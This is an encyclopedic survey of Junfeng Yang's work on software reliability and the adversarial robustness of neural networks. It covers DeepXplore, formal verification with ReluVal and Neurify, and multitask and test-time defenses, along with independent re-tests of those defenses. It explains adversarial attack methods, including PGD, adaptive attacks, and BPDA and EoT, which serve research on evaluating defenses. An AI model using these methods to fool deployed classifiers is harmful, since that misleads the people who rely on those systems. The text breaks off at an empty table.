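# Junfeng Yang's research on the adversarial robustness of neural networks

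## From finding software bugs to attacking neural networks, up to 2018

Junfeng Yang is a professor of computer science at Columbia University who works on the reliability and security of software, including software that contains neural networks. A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units, called neurons, using numerical weights learned from data rather than rules written by a programmer. Networks that classify ordinary photographs very well can fail when someone deliberately makes a small change to a photograph, often one too small for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep giving the right answer despite such changes. Yang's papers on the subject are joint work, and students led most of them.

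Yang's home page at Columbia University gives the aim of the research as "principled, practical techniques to make AI and software systems more reliable and secure". Yang worked on software first, completing a PhD at Stanford on finding errors in storage systems before joining the Columbia faculty in 2008, according to Columbia's staff profile, *Junfeng Yang*.

### Bugs in file systems

A file system has to recover from a crash at any moment, even when it has written only half of a change to disk. Ordinary testing handles this poorly because the number of possible crash points and orderings grows exponentially. Model checking instead uses a program to work systematically through the states a system can reach and check each one against a rule, such as that no saved file may disappear. In *Using Model Checking to Find Serious File System Errors*, Yang, Twohey and colleagues built such a checker,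 FiSC, and ran it on ext3, JFS and ReiserFS, three widely used, already heavily tested file systems. FiSC found 32 serious bugs, including three security holes. Yang and colleagues reported in their conference talk that ten of the bugs could destroy the root directory beyond recovery.

Yang, Can Sar and Dawson Engler described a second tool, eXplode, in *EXPLODE* (2006). It needed no source code, so it could check more systems than the first. They ran it on ten file systems, three version control systems, a database, a network file system, a disk array and a virtual machine, and found bugs in every one, 36 in total.

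Both tools depend on a rule that a machine can check. Storage has a simple one, which is that the data read back must match the data written. Nobody has such a rule for a network that labels photographs, since a program that could always identify the correct label would make the network unnecessary.

### DeepXplore

*DeepXplore* (2017) made up for the missing rule with an established software-testing method, which runs several programs built for the same job on the same input. Where their outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong. Kexin Pei, then a PhD student at Columbia, wrote the paper with Yinzhi Cao, Yang and Suman Jana.

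The tool starts from an unlabeled input *x*, the seed, which all the networks place in the same class *c*. It picks one network *j* at random and then changes *x* in small steps so as to raise

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here *F<sub>k</sub>(x)[c]* is the probability that network *k* assigns to class *c*. The first two terms push network *j* away from the original answer while keeping the other networks on it. In the last term, *f<sub>n</sub>* is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated, and the two λ values set the balance between these goals. DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and changes the input by following the gradient with respect to it, whereas training adjusts the weights for given inputs. When the networks' answers differ, DeepXplore stores the altered input as a test and moves to the next seed.

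The last term is meant to increase neuron coverage, a measure the paper introduced. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one input in the test set. It is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests has run. Code coverage is almost useless for measuring how thoroughly a network has been tested. Ten random inputs ran all the code for every network in the study, but with the threshold at 0.75 they activated fewer than 34% of the neurons in any of them.

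DeepXplore also changes inputs differently from earlier attacks. Adversarial noise changes each pixel by its own tiny amount, so the picture looks the same to a person. DeepXplore imitates conditions a camera might meet. Its lighting constraint brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount. Other constraints place a small rectangle over part of the image, as if something blocked the lens, or scatter black specks like dirt. For Android malware, the tool may add entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, but not delete them, so the malware keeps working. The changes to images can be large and visible because DeepXplore uses agreement among the other networks in place of a human label.

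DeepXplore tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, general photographs, driving video, PDF files and Android apps. From 2,000 seed inputs, it found between 789 and 2,000 inputs per network on which the networks' outputs differed, at about one per second on a laptop. One driving network correctly steered left on a bend but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy of the same frame. The tests covered 34.4% more neurons on average than random inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. Adding 100 of the new inputs, labeled by majority vote, to the training data of digit classifiers improved accuracy by 1 to 3% more than adding the same number of random or adversarial inputs.

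The method needs at least two networks, and it misses any mistake that all of them share. Pei and colleagues thought shared mistakes were unlikely because developers build and train their networks independently. That seems optimistic, since the three digit classifiers in their study learned from the same images, as did the three driving networks, and adversarial examples made for one network often fool another trained on similar data.

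Neuron coverage has held up less well than the failures that DeepXplore found, and the paper's own evidence for it was thin. On handwritten digits, adding the coverage term raised coverage by only a little over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements, from 871 to 776 in the first of three runs. The paper argued that the tests became more diverse, but it measured diversity as the distance between each altered image and its seed, and an image can be far from its seed without exposing a new kind of fault.

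In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the measure on a larger scale. They added a term that rewards coverage to two standard attacks, generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, and checked whether suites with higher coverage fooled the networks more often. Of 64 correlations, 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The design biases the result somewhat because rewarding coverage interferes with the attack, and average attack success fell from 65% to 35% as the coverage term was given more weight. The study is therefore mainly evidence against using coverage as a goal when generating tests, and the researchers don't call the measure useless.

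Similarly, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults found in high-coverage testing probably come more from the adversarial search than from the coverage. The question is hard to settle because the field still has no comprehensive benchmark of real faults and has judged coverage measures mostly on adversarial examples, as Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*. *LeCov* (2024) calls the existing measures inadequate for language models because they ignore how activations change as the model generates text.

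Yang's home page credits DeepXplore with bringing coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks and with influencing Google's TensorFuzz. Coverage-guided fuzzing repeatedly mutates inputs and keeps the mutants that reach new behavior. *TensorFuzz* (2018) credits Pei and colleagues with neuron coverage but describes itself as the first work, to its authors' knowledge, to explore coverage-guided fuzzing for neural networks. Whether DeepXplore was the first to do this depends on how broadly one defines the term, because it follows gradients instead of mutating inputs at random.

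### ReluVal and Neurify

Testing cannot prove that a network has no failures left. In 2018 Yang, Pei and Jana, with Shiqi Wang and Justin Whitehouse, published two tools that can prove this for a stated range of inputs.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, presented ReluVal, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. Their example is a toy network that steers a drone. The distance *x* to an intruder lies between 4 and 6, its angle of approach *y* lies between 1 and 5, and the steering output must not exceed 20. One hidden neuron computes 2*x* + 3*y*, which lies between 11 and 27, and another computes *x* + *y*, which lies between 5 and 11. The output is the first minus the second, so plain interval arithmetic gives a range from 0 to 22 and the proof fails. The output can't reach 22, because *x* and *y* would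 have to be at their highest for the first neuron and at their lowest for the second. ReluVal keeps the formulas and subtracts them before computing the range. The result, *x* + 2*y*, lies between 6 and 16, which proves that the output stays within the limit.

The difficulty comes from the ReLU, a common type of neuron that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When a neuron's input could be either positive or negative, no single linear formula describes its output, so ReluVal uses numerical bounds instead. If the resulting range is too wide to decide the question, ReluVal splits the input range in half and analyzes each half separately.

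The main test was ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. ReluVal settled all 15 properties tested and was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, the leading solver at the time. It also found violations of all 40 properties in a separate set that the networks were known to violate. On the same set, the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong and widely used search for adversarial examples, found violations of 24 properties when it started from 50 points and only 6 when it started from 10. An attack's failure to find a violation is therefore weak evidence of safety, a point that recurs with every defense in Yang's later work.

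Neurify, from Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, tightened the weak step. For a ReLU whose input *z* runs from a negative value *l* to a positive value *u*, it traps the output between two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

Neurify can therefore carry the formulas through the neuron, though they become somewhat less precise. If they are too imprecise to give an answer, it splits each of the uncertain neurons that most influence the output into a positive and a negative case, and passes the cases to a linear solver. Neurify ran about 20 times faster than ReluVal on ACAS Xu and could handle a self-driving network with more than 10,000 ReLUs.

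Neurify checked whether changes to a road image could shift the network's steering angle by 30 degrees or more, with up to an hour for each of ten images. When each input value could change by at most 1, it proved that the shift stayed below 30 degrees for five images and reached no verdict on the other five. With a limit of 2, it proved this for one image and found violations for two. With a limit of 8, it found violations for all ten.

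### Attack, defense and evaluation

By 2018, Yang and colleagues could test networks for this failure or prove its absence. Since a proof doesn't help when a network has the fault, the remaining option was to build networks that resist it. The ReluVal paper had already listed this as future work and suggested feeding the tool's counterexamples back into training. Most of Yang's robustness research from 2019 on takes this approach, using terms the wider field had settled on by then.

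An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed to make a network give a wrong output. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, it is usually a limit on the change to each pixel value, such as 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

Simple arithmetic shows why so small a budget can be enough. Take a linear score, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01, half of them positive and half negative. The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value that has a negative one. A single value moves the score by about 0.0003, but all of them move it in the same direction:

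$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

If scores above zero mean "cat" and the image started at 0.9, the label flips. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.017, because most of the contributions cancel. Darkening the whole image by 8/255 would not move the score, because the positive and negative weights balance. The attack does harm because of the direction it chooses, so accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to accuracy under attack.

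When the score is linear, one step finds the worst change. In a real network the best direction shifts as the input moves, so the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many steps. PGD searches for a change δ that makes the network's loss, its measure of error on the true label, as large as possible while keeping every entry of δ within ε of zero. Each step moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then cuts any pixel's total change back to ε if it is larger.

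Adversarial training turns the attack into a defense. For each batch of training images, the procedure first runs an attack such as PGD against the current network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here *h<sub>θ</sub>* is the network with weights θ, and *y* is the correct label. With ten attack steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The network also usually loses some accuracy on unchanged images.

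Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under any attack within the budget. Testing with one attack gives only an upper bound. If PGD leaves 50 of 100 images correctly classified, a better attack may leave 45 or none, but the other 50 still count as failures. Proofs give a lower bound. On a digit classifier with 98.28% accuracy, ReluVal proved for 956 of 1,000 test images that no change of at most 1 per pixel would alter the output. With a limit of 2, it proved this for 721. Such proofs were not feasible for the larger networks in common use, so researchers had to rely on attacks.

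The gap matters most when a defense interferes with the attack. PGD depends on a useful gradient, and a defense that rounds pixel values or adds randomness can spoil the gradient without making the network more robust. The high robust accuracy measured with PGD is then meaningless. The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defense. For example, it can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation or average the gradient over many random draws. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks released in 2020, made comparisons more uniform, but only among defenses that do not change at test time. A defense that runs extra computation on each input must still be tested with an attack designed for it.

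Yang taught a graduate course on the security and robustness of machine learning systems every spring from 2018 to 2021, and again in the fall of 2021. Over the same years, he worked on making networks resistant to attack with Chengzhi Mao and Carl Vondrick, a computer vision researcher at Columbia. Mao, who finished a PhD in Yang's group in 2023, was first author of most of the papers. In their early work, they changed how networks were trained, and in a 2020 paper they proposed that a network might be easier to fool when it has trained on too few tasks.

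## Changing how networks are trained, 2019 to 2020, and the re-test of the multitask claim

The collaboration's first training method came a year before the multitask paper. In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) studied what a PGD attack does inside a classifier by comparing the representations of clean and attacked images. A representation here is the list of numbers an image produces in the network's second-to-last layer. In an undefended network, the representations of attacked truck photographs misclassified as birds were in the middle of the cluster of real birds. Adversarial training moved some of them out of the cluster, but most stayed inside.

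Mao and colleagues therefore added a term to adversarial training that acts on the representation directly. This triplet loss compares an adversarial image *x′<sub>a</sub>* with a clean image *x<sub>p</sub>* of the same true class and a clean image *x<sub>n</sub>* of another class:

$$\big[\, D(x'_a, x_p) - D(x'_a, x_n) + \alpha \,\big]_+$$

*D* is a distance based on the angle between two representations, and the bracket is set to zero if it is negative. The loss is zero once the adversarial image is closer to its own class than to the other one by a margin α. Until then, training moves *x′<sub>a</sub>* toward *x<sub>p</sub>* and away from *x<sub>n</sub>*. Most images of other classes are already far enough away to add nothing to the loss, so the method uses the nearest one in the current training batch.

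On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting network had 50.03% accuracy under 20-step PGD with 20 random restarts, compared with 45.21% for a network trained with plain adversarial training. Choosing *x<sub>n</sub>* at random gave only 45.55%, so nearly all of the gain depended on choosing a nearby image. Accuracy on clean images was slightly lower than with plain adversarial training, at 86.21% compared with 87.14%.

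An independent test confirmed most of the gain. Croce and Hein (2020), who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, measured 47.41% for the triplet network and 44.04% for plain adversarial training. The lead shrank from 4.8 points to 3.4. This correction was mild compared with others in their study, where 13 of 49 networks scored more than ten points below their published figures.

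### The multitask theorem

The triplet loss still trains a network for a single task. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* that training for only one task partly explains why networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

Their multitask models have one shared feature extractor and a separate output branch for each task. One branch might label every pixel as road, car, person and so on (semantic segmentation), while another estimates each point's distance. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the tasks' losses. An attacker can try to raise this joint loss, which harms all the tasks, or the loss of one chosen task.

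The theorem concerns the attack on all tasks. For a small budget ε, the most an attacker can raise a loss is roughly ε times the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the image, so the average length of that gradient serves as a measure of vulnerability. Let *r<sub>i</sub>* be the gradient for task *i*. With *M* equally weighted tasks, the joint gradient *R* is the average of the *r<sub>i</sub>*, and its expected squared length is

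$$\mathbb{E}\|R\|^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\Big(\sum_{i} \mathbb{E}\|r_i\|^2 + 2\sum_{j<i} \mathbb{E}[\,r_i \cdot r_j\,]\Big)$$

Suppose that every task's gradient has the same expected squared length σ² and that every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ. The first sum is then *M*σ². There are *M*(*M*−1)/2 pairs, so the second term comes to *M*(*M*−1)ρσ². Dividing by *M*² and taking the square root gives

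$$\text{vulnerability} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

A single task scores 1 on this scale. Four unrelated tasks (ρ = 0) score 0.50, and four tasks with a correlation of 0.5 score 0.79. Each added task helps less, because the score never falls below √ρ, which is about 0.71 when ρ is 0.5. If the tasks are unrelated, this lower limit is zero, and Mao and colleagues concluded that with infinitely many such tasks, no adversarial example could fool them all.

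The reason is that when four tasks have gradients that are equally long and at right angles to each other, the best joint direction runs between them, and a step in that direction raises each task's loss half as fast as a step aimed at that task alone. An attacker targeting only one task can take the direct step, so the theorem doesn't show that multitask training protects against single-task attacks. That claim rests entirely on experiments. Yang and colleagues later reused the theorem's argument to justify a method that repairs images at test time.

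Segmentation was a convenient way to check the formula, since each labeled pixel can count as a task. The researchers took a network already trained on Cityscapes, a set of photographs of city streets, and attacked random subsets of its output pixels. As the subsets grew, the joint gradient became shorter and accuracy under attack rose. The improvement was fastest at the start, when the chosen pixels were far apart and nearly unrelated, as the formula predicts.

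Adding whole tasks to a network trained on Taskonomy, a set of indoor photographs with labels for many tasks, also shortened the gradient, except when the new task was depth estimation. Mao and colleagues attributed this to the large range of depth values, which produces large losses and therefore large gradients. The reduction thus depends on the tasks' gradients being similar in size. If one task has a gradient of length 1 and an unrelated task has one of length 10, their average has a length of about 5, so adding the second task makes the joint measure about five times worse.

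### Experiments on one task and on several

Under a joint attack on Cityscapes, a network trained on segmentation, depth estimation and image reconstruction scored 16.36 mIoU on segmentation, compared with 15.75 for a network trained on segmentation alone. The multitask network's depth error was 5.81, compared with 6.81 for a network trained only on depth.

For attacks on a single task, Mao and colleagues trained networks with a weight of 1 on the main task and a much smaller weight on the auxiliary task. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Adding image reconstruction as the auxiliary task raised the segmentation score from 10.15 to 11.22 mIoU under 100-step PGD, and from 48.58 to 49.61 on clean images. The improvement was consistent across attacks but small compared with the damage, since PGD still removed more than three quarters of the clean score.

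The broadest experiment used 11 tasks from Taskonomy. Mao and colleagues trained one network for each task alone and 110 more, one for each pairing of a main task with an auxiliary task. They attacked the main task with 50-step PGD, again at 4/255. In 90 of the 110 pairs, the main task did better than it had alone. The average relative improvement over the single-task score was 10.23% across all pairs, but a few very large gains raise that average, and the median is about 7.6%. Segmentation improved with every partner, most of all with depth estimation, which raised it from 13.36 to 19.32 mIoU. Image reconstruction did slightly worse on average when it was the main task.

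These figures probably overstate the method's benefit a little. For each pair, Mao and colleagues tried auxiliary weights of 0.1 and 0.01 and kept whichever gave the higher robust accuracy. They tried each single-task network only once, and taking the better of two results raises the average even when the extra task has no effect.

Adversarial training also produced higher scores when combined with multitask training. On Cityscapes, they tested with Houdini, an attack that directly targets the mIoU score. Under this attack, an adversarially trained segmentation network scored 17.05, and one that also learned depth scored 19.45. The multitask network also scored higher on clean images, at 43.27 against 41.95. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the multitask procedure updated the network on two sets of attacked images for every batch, while the single-task procedure used one. Of the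 two sets, one was aimed at segmentation alone and the other at both tasks. Some of the 2.4-point gain under attack may therefore come from more training on more varied attacks.

### The re-test on 935 models

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) tested the claim on a much larger scale in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*. They used the same 11 Taskonomy tasks and trained 935 multitask models, each with a main task and one or more auxiliary tasks. Their standard attack was 25-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, twice that of the original single-task attacks, and they weighted all tasks equally. They left out Cityscapes, arguing that such datasets have less variety and are weak even against attacks on one task.

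In the re-test, the original result held under only some limits on the attacker. Extra tasks made networks more robust when the limit applied to the total size of the change across the image, known as the ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm. They did not reliably do so when the limit applied to each pixel value separately, known as the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm, whether the attack targeted one task or all of them. The re-test also covered maximum changes from 4/255 to 32/255, and there was no reliable benefit above 4/255. The original single-task results, which used 4/255, may therefore be correct, but only for weak attacks.

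The theorem's proof uses the ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm, which limits the total change to an image, and this choice matters. If two tasks depend on different parts of the image, the attacker has to divide the change between them, so each task is harmed less than it would be alone. Under a per-pixel limit, changing the pixels that matter to one task uses up none of the allowance for the other. The attacker can then harm each task as much as if it were the only target, and the theorem's advantage disappears. This may explain part of the gap between the two norms, though Ghamizi and colleagues did not test it.

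Ghamizi and colleagues found that larger networks did worse than the ResNet18 in their main experiments. They trained ResNet50 and ResNet152 on pairs drawn from five tasks. When the attack targeted one task, 80% of these multitask models were more vulnerable than the corresponding single-task model.

The paper's detailed results for ResNet18 are more mixed than its summary, which states that single-task models were no more vulnerable than multitask ones to per-pixel attacks. Of the 20 task pairs with reported figures, 11 were less vulnerable to single-task PGD than the main task alone. Segmentation became more vulnerable whichever task it was paired with, while edge detection and the estimation of surface angles always became less vulnerable when paired. These results support the conclusion that adding tasks is an unreliable defense, but not that it never helps.

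The two studies also used different measures: Mao and colleagues compared scores under attack, while Ghamizi and colleagues compared relative vulnerability, the increase in error under attack divided by the error on clean images. A network can look worse on this second measure because it makes fewer errors on clean images. If an attack raises one network's error from 0.10 to 0.50, its relative vulnerability is 4. If it raises another's from 0.05 to 0.45, the figure is 8, even though the second network makes fewer errors both with and without the attack. Since auxiliary tasks often improve clean performance, relative vulnerability may make networks trained with them look less robust.

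### Which tasks help

Ghamizi and colleagues argued that the number of tasks matters less than how vulnerable each one is. They defined a task's marginal vulnerability as the change in the joint loss's vulnerability when the attacker adds that task to the set under attack. For equally weighted tasks, they showed that to a first approximation

$$\text{marginal vulnerability} \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\|r_{N+1}\| + \max_{i \le N} \mathbb{E}\|r_i\|\Big)$$

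where task *N*+1 is the new one. The limit depends on the gradient of the new task and on the largest gradient among the old ones, and the number of tasks does not appear in it. It is only an upper limit, so it permits an increase in vulnerability without proving that one will happen.

The experiment is more persuasive. They trained networks on five tasks, then attacked one task, two tasks, and up to all five at once. Vulnerability often rose as more tasks were attacked, with the main increase when segmentation was added. Segmentation used a different type of loss from the other tasks, so part of that increase may reflect the scale of the loss. Mao and colleagues had encountered the same problem with depth.

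If a dominant task causes the problem, giving it less weight in training could help. Ghamizi and colleagues tried this with weights that earlier researchers had tuned for clean performance, and it seemed to work very well against ordinary PGD. The relative vulnerability of segmentation was 0.82 alone and between 0.86 and 0.97 with an equally weighted partner task, but only between 0.52 and 0.58 with the tuned weights.

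The improvement came from weaknesses in the attack. Auto-PGD, the part of AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, brought segmentation back to between 0.88 and 0.93 with either set of weights. Ghamizi and colleagues also removed the benefit with an attack they designed, which rebalances the tasks at every step so that it still harms those contributing little to the joint loss. The tuned weights had made effective attack directions harder for PGD to find but had not removed them, much like defenses that make the gradient less useful to an attacker.

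The benefit of choosing the right partner task held up better. Under Auto-PGD, with equal weights, the vulnerability of depth estimation fell from 23.88 to 13.50 when the network also learned a second measure of depth. The best partner was therefore nearly the same task, whereas according to the theorem, unrelated tasks are better for resisting joint attacks. Adding segmentation reduced the vulnerability of surface-angle estimation from 19.02 to 12.99. No partner helped edge detection under this attack, as its vulnerability rose from 81.77 alone to at least 135 with any of the other four tasks.

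Training every combination to find the good ones takes a lot of computation, so Ghamizi and colleagues looked for shortcuts. The vulnerability of a task combination in ResNet18 correlated strongly with its vulnerability in ResNet50, at 0.94. Vulnerability measured after a third of the usual training time was a weaker guide, with a correlation of 0.55. Performance on clean images had the highest correlation, 0.98, but some of that comes from the formula for relative vulnerability, which includes clean error.

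### Auxiliary tasks in adversarial training

The re-test did not cover adversarial training, where the 2020 paper had also reported a gain. *GAT* (Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined this setting with a method called guided adversarial training. The method adds an output branch for an auxiliary task, generates attacks against the main task only, and removes the extra branch after training. At each batch, it recalculates the weights of all the losses to try to find a change to the network that reduces every loss. A further term discourages the tasks' gradients from diverging.

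They tested three auxiliary tasks on CIFAR-10. In Macro, the network classifies the image as a vehicle or an animal. In Jigsaw, it predicts how the pieces of an image were scrambled, and in Rotation, how far the image was rotated.

| Auxiliary task | Robust accuracy, main test | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.09% | 27.01% |
| Macro | 48.38% | 32.54% |
| Jigsaw | 32.95% | 29.63% |
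| Rotation | 36.13% | 13.82% |

Only Macro helped in both tests. The ten original labels already determine whether an image shows a vehicle or an animal, so Macro adds no new information and its benefit must come from how it shapes training. That benefit depended on the weighting. With equal weights, Macro reduced robust accuracy in the main test to 32.16%, below that of the network with no auxiliary task. The figures for Jigsaw are inconsistent. Ghamizi and colleagues reported lower accuracy under Auto-PGD alone (23.00%) than under AutoAttack, which includes Auto-PGD and counts an image as lost if any of its attacks succeeds.

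The baseline was also weak. Croce and Hein had measured 44.04% under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training on the same dataset with the same budget, well above the 32.54% for the best network here. The comparison is rough because the networks and training procedures differed, but it leaves open whether Macro would improve a strong baseline. The gains were larger on chest X-rays, where training images are scarcer. Adding the task of predicting the patient's gender raised a robustness score for detecting a collapsed lung area from 58.75% to 83.34%.

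### Attacks that exploit several tasks

Mao and colleagues had suggested that a car performing several tasks would be safer because, if an attacker fooled one, the car could still rely on another. In *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented an attack that raises the loss of the target task while holding down the losses of the others, adjusting the balance at every step. It degraded one task while the rest kept their normal performance, even in adversarially trained networks. The other tasks remain usable, as Mao and colleagues expected in 2020, but their normal performance helps the attacker by hiding the failure of the targeted task.

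A more recent approach is to detect attacks by checking whether tasks disagree. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, ran an object detector and a segmentation model on the same driving images and checked whether they found the same objects in the same places. They used a separate network for each task, partly because attacks transfer easily between networks with similar feature extractors. When the detector and the segmentation model both used ResNet50, an attack on the detector reduced the segmentation model's score from 19.8 to 1.5. When the detector used a different type of extractor, the score fell to about 10. They concluded that separate extractors may be safer than the shared one in a standard multitask model.

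Using two tasks did not stop a joint attack. With a budget of 16/255, Chen and colleagues attacked a detector and a segmentation model that had different extractors, and reduced the detector's score from 29.8 to 0.12 and the segmentation model's from 19.8 to 0.37. But the two models failed in different ways, and their agreement fell from 0.91 on clean images to 0.34. An adaptive attack that also rewarded agreement raised it to 0.52 but did less damage. Even when the attack put almost all its weight on agreement, the detection method ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one about 95% of the time. The method can reject such an image but can't recover the correct output.

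## Repairing attacked images at test time, 2021 to 2023, and what stronger attacks showed

Rejecting a suspicious image leaves the user without an answer. In *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (2021), Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, again including Yang and Vondrick, tried to recover the correct answer by altering the attacked image before classifying it. The defense runs only at test time, so a user can add it to a network someone else has trained.

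### Repairing an image without its label

The defender can't directly lower the classifier's loss on the true label again without knowing the label. Mao and colleagues instead lowered a self-supervised contrastive loss, which measures how well a network recognizes that two altered copies come from the same picture.

The defense makes four copies of the incoming image by random cropping and color changes and runs each through the classifier up to its second-to-last layer. A small extra network, which the researchers trained on clean images, turns the result into a vector *z*. For two copies *i* and *j* of the same image, the loss is

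$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\cos(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

The sum also includes copies of other images, and τ is 0.2. The loss is low when copies of one image have similar vectors and copies of different images do not. For example, with one matching copy and one copy of another image, the loss is about 0.02 if the similarities are 0.9 and 0.1, and about 0.31 if they are 0.5 and 0.3.

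Attacks on the classifier raised this loss even though the attacker didn't target it. This is expected, because the small network takes its input from the classifier's features, which the attack distorts.

The repair is like a PGD attack in reverse. It adds random noise to the incoming image, then takes 40 steps that lower the contrastive loss, with a limit of 16/255 per pixel, twice the attacker's limit. The original classifier then labels the result. The defense repairs every image because it can't detect which ones are attacked.

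The best CIFAR-10 result came from adding the repair to an adversarially trained network that had also learned from unlabeled images:

| Attack | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 steps | 62.30% | 64.64% |
| Carlini-Wagner (C&W), 200 steps | 60.90% | 63.83% |
| AutoAttack | 60.22% | 67.79% |

The repair also raised the accuracy of a network without adversarial training from 0% to 34.4%. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 28.52% to 31.32% under 20-step PGD with a budget of 4/255.

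In all these tests, the attacker targeted the classifier alone, and the researchers then applied the repair to the attacked images. The AutoAttack row should have been a warning, because AutoAttack did the most damage to the network without the repair and the least with it. The same reversal occurred for all six CIFAR-10 networks in the study.

### The adaptive attack and the theorem

Mao and colleagues argued that the repair would hold up even if the attacker knew about it, because the attacker would then have to fool two objectives at once. They tested this with an attack that maximizes

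$$L_c(x_a, y) - \lambda\, L_s(x_a)$$

where *L<sub>c</sub>* is the classification loss and *L<sub>s</sub>* is the contrastive loss of the attacked image *x<sub>a</sub>*. A larger λ makes the image look more normal to the contrastive network, which leaves less for the repair to correct. At λ = 4, the repair no longer helped: accuracy was 70.60% without it and 70.55% with it. But at λ = 0 the attack had reduced accuracy to 64.64% despite the repair, so the attacker did better by ignoring the defense. Mao and colleagues called this a "lose-lose situation for the attacker" and linked it to their earlier multitask argument.

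The experiment shows only that this attack is weak. An attacker needs an image that the classifier still gets wrong after the repair, whatever its contrastive loss. An attack can search for such an image directly by tracing how each pixel affects the final label through the repair. Mao and colleagues discussed an attack of this kind but set it aside because its gradients would be unstable. Unstable gradients make a defense harder to test without making it more robust.

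They also offered a theorem based on Fano's inequality, which limits how accurate a prediction can be for a given amount of information. With *n* equally common classes and *I* bits of information about the class, the error rate *e* must satisfy

$$H(e) + e \log_2(n-1) \;\ge\; \log_2 n - I$$

where *H(e)* is the entropy of an event with probability *e*. More information allows a lower error rate and so raises the upper bound on accuracy. According to the theorem, the repair supplies the correct answer to the self-supervised task, and this raises the bound if the answer carries extra information about the class.

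The upper bound on accuracy can rise without accuracy itself improving. With ten classes, going from 2.0 to 2.2 bits raises the bound from about 81% to about 84%, but a network that scores 60% could stay at 60%. Under the theorem, the lower bound also can't fall, because extra information can't make predictions worse. That reasoning applies to an ideal predictor. A fixed network can do worse when its input changes, and this one lost accuracy on clean images as larger repairs were allowed.

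It is also doubtful that this loss satisfies the theorem's condition. The correct answer to the contrastive task is that copies of the same image belong together, whether the image shows a truck or a bird, so it is hard to see what information that answer adds about the class. A better explanation for the measured gains is that the attacked image still contains plenty of information about its class, and the repair sometimes changes the image so that the classifier can use that information.

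### The re-evaluation of 2022

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defenses that adjust the input or the network at test time, including this one. They attributed the AutoAttack result to the software returning an image unaltered when it can't fool the network. This makes no difference when the same network classifies the returned images, since it would classify that image correctly anyway.

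Mao and colleagues, however, had run AutoAttack on the static model, the classifier without the repair, and then passed the resulting images to the full defense. The static model resisted the attack on about 60% of images, so most of the images the defense received were clean. AutoAttack also doesn't try to increase the model's confidence in a wrong answer once it has found one. Many of its successful images may therefore lie just past the boundary between two classes, where a small change can return them to the correct class.

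Croce and colleagues first reproduced the original result, measuring 67.0% accuracy with AutoAttack. They then switched to a version of Auto-PGD that always returns the most damaging image it finds, even if that image does not fool the static model. Accuracy fell to 63.9%, almost the same as the original C&W figure.

These were still attacks on the static model. To attack the full defense, they needed the gradient of the final loss with respect to the incoming image, which depends on all 40 repair steps. Some parts of the repair are hard to differentiate, and over many steps the gradient can vanish or explode. They combined two standard techniques to deal with this:

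- **Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** runs the defense normally but replaces the difficult step with a simpler one when computing the gradient. The usual replacement is the identity. The attacker computes the gradient at the repaired image and applies it to the incoming image as if the repair had changed nothing.
- **Expectation over transformation (EoT)** averages the gradient over several runs of a random defense. The repair uses random noise and random crops, so a change that works in one run may fail in the next. Croce and colleagues averaged over 16 runs.

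| Model and attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
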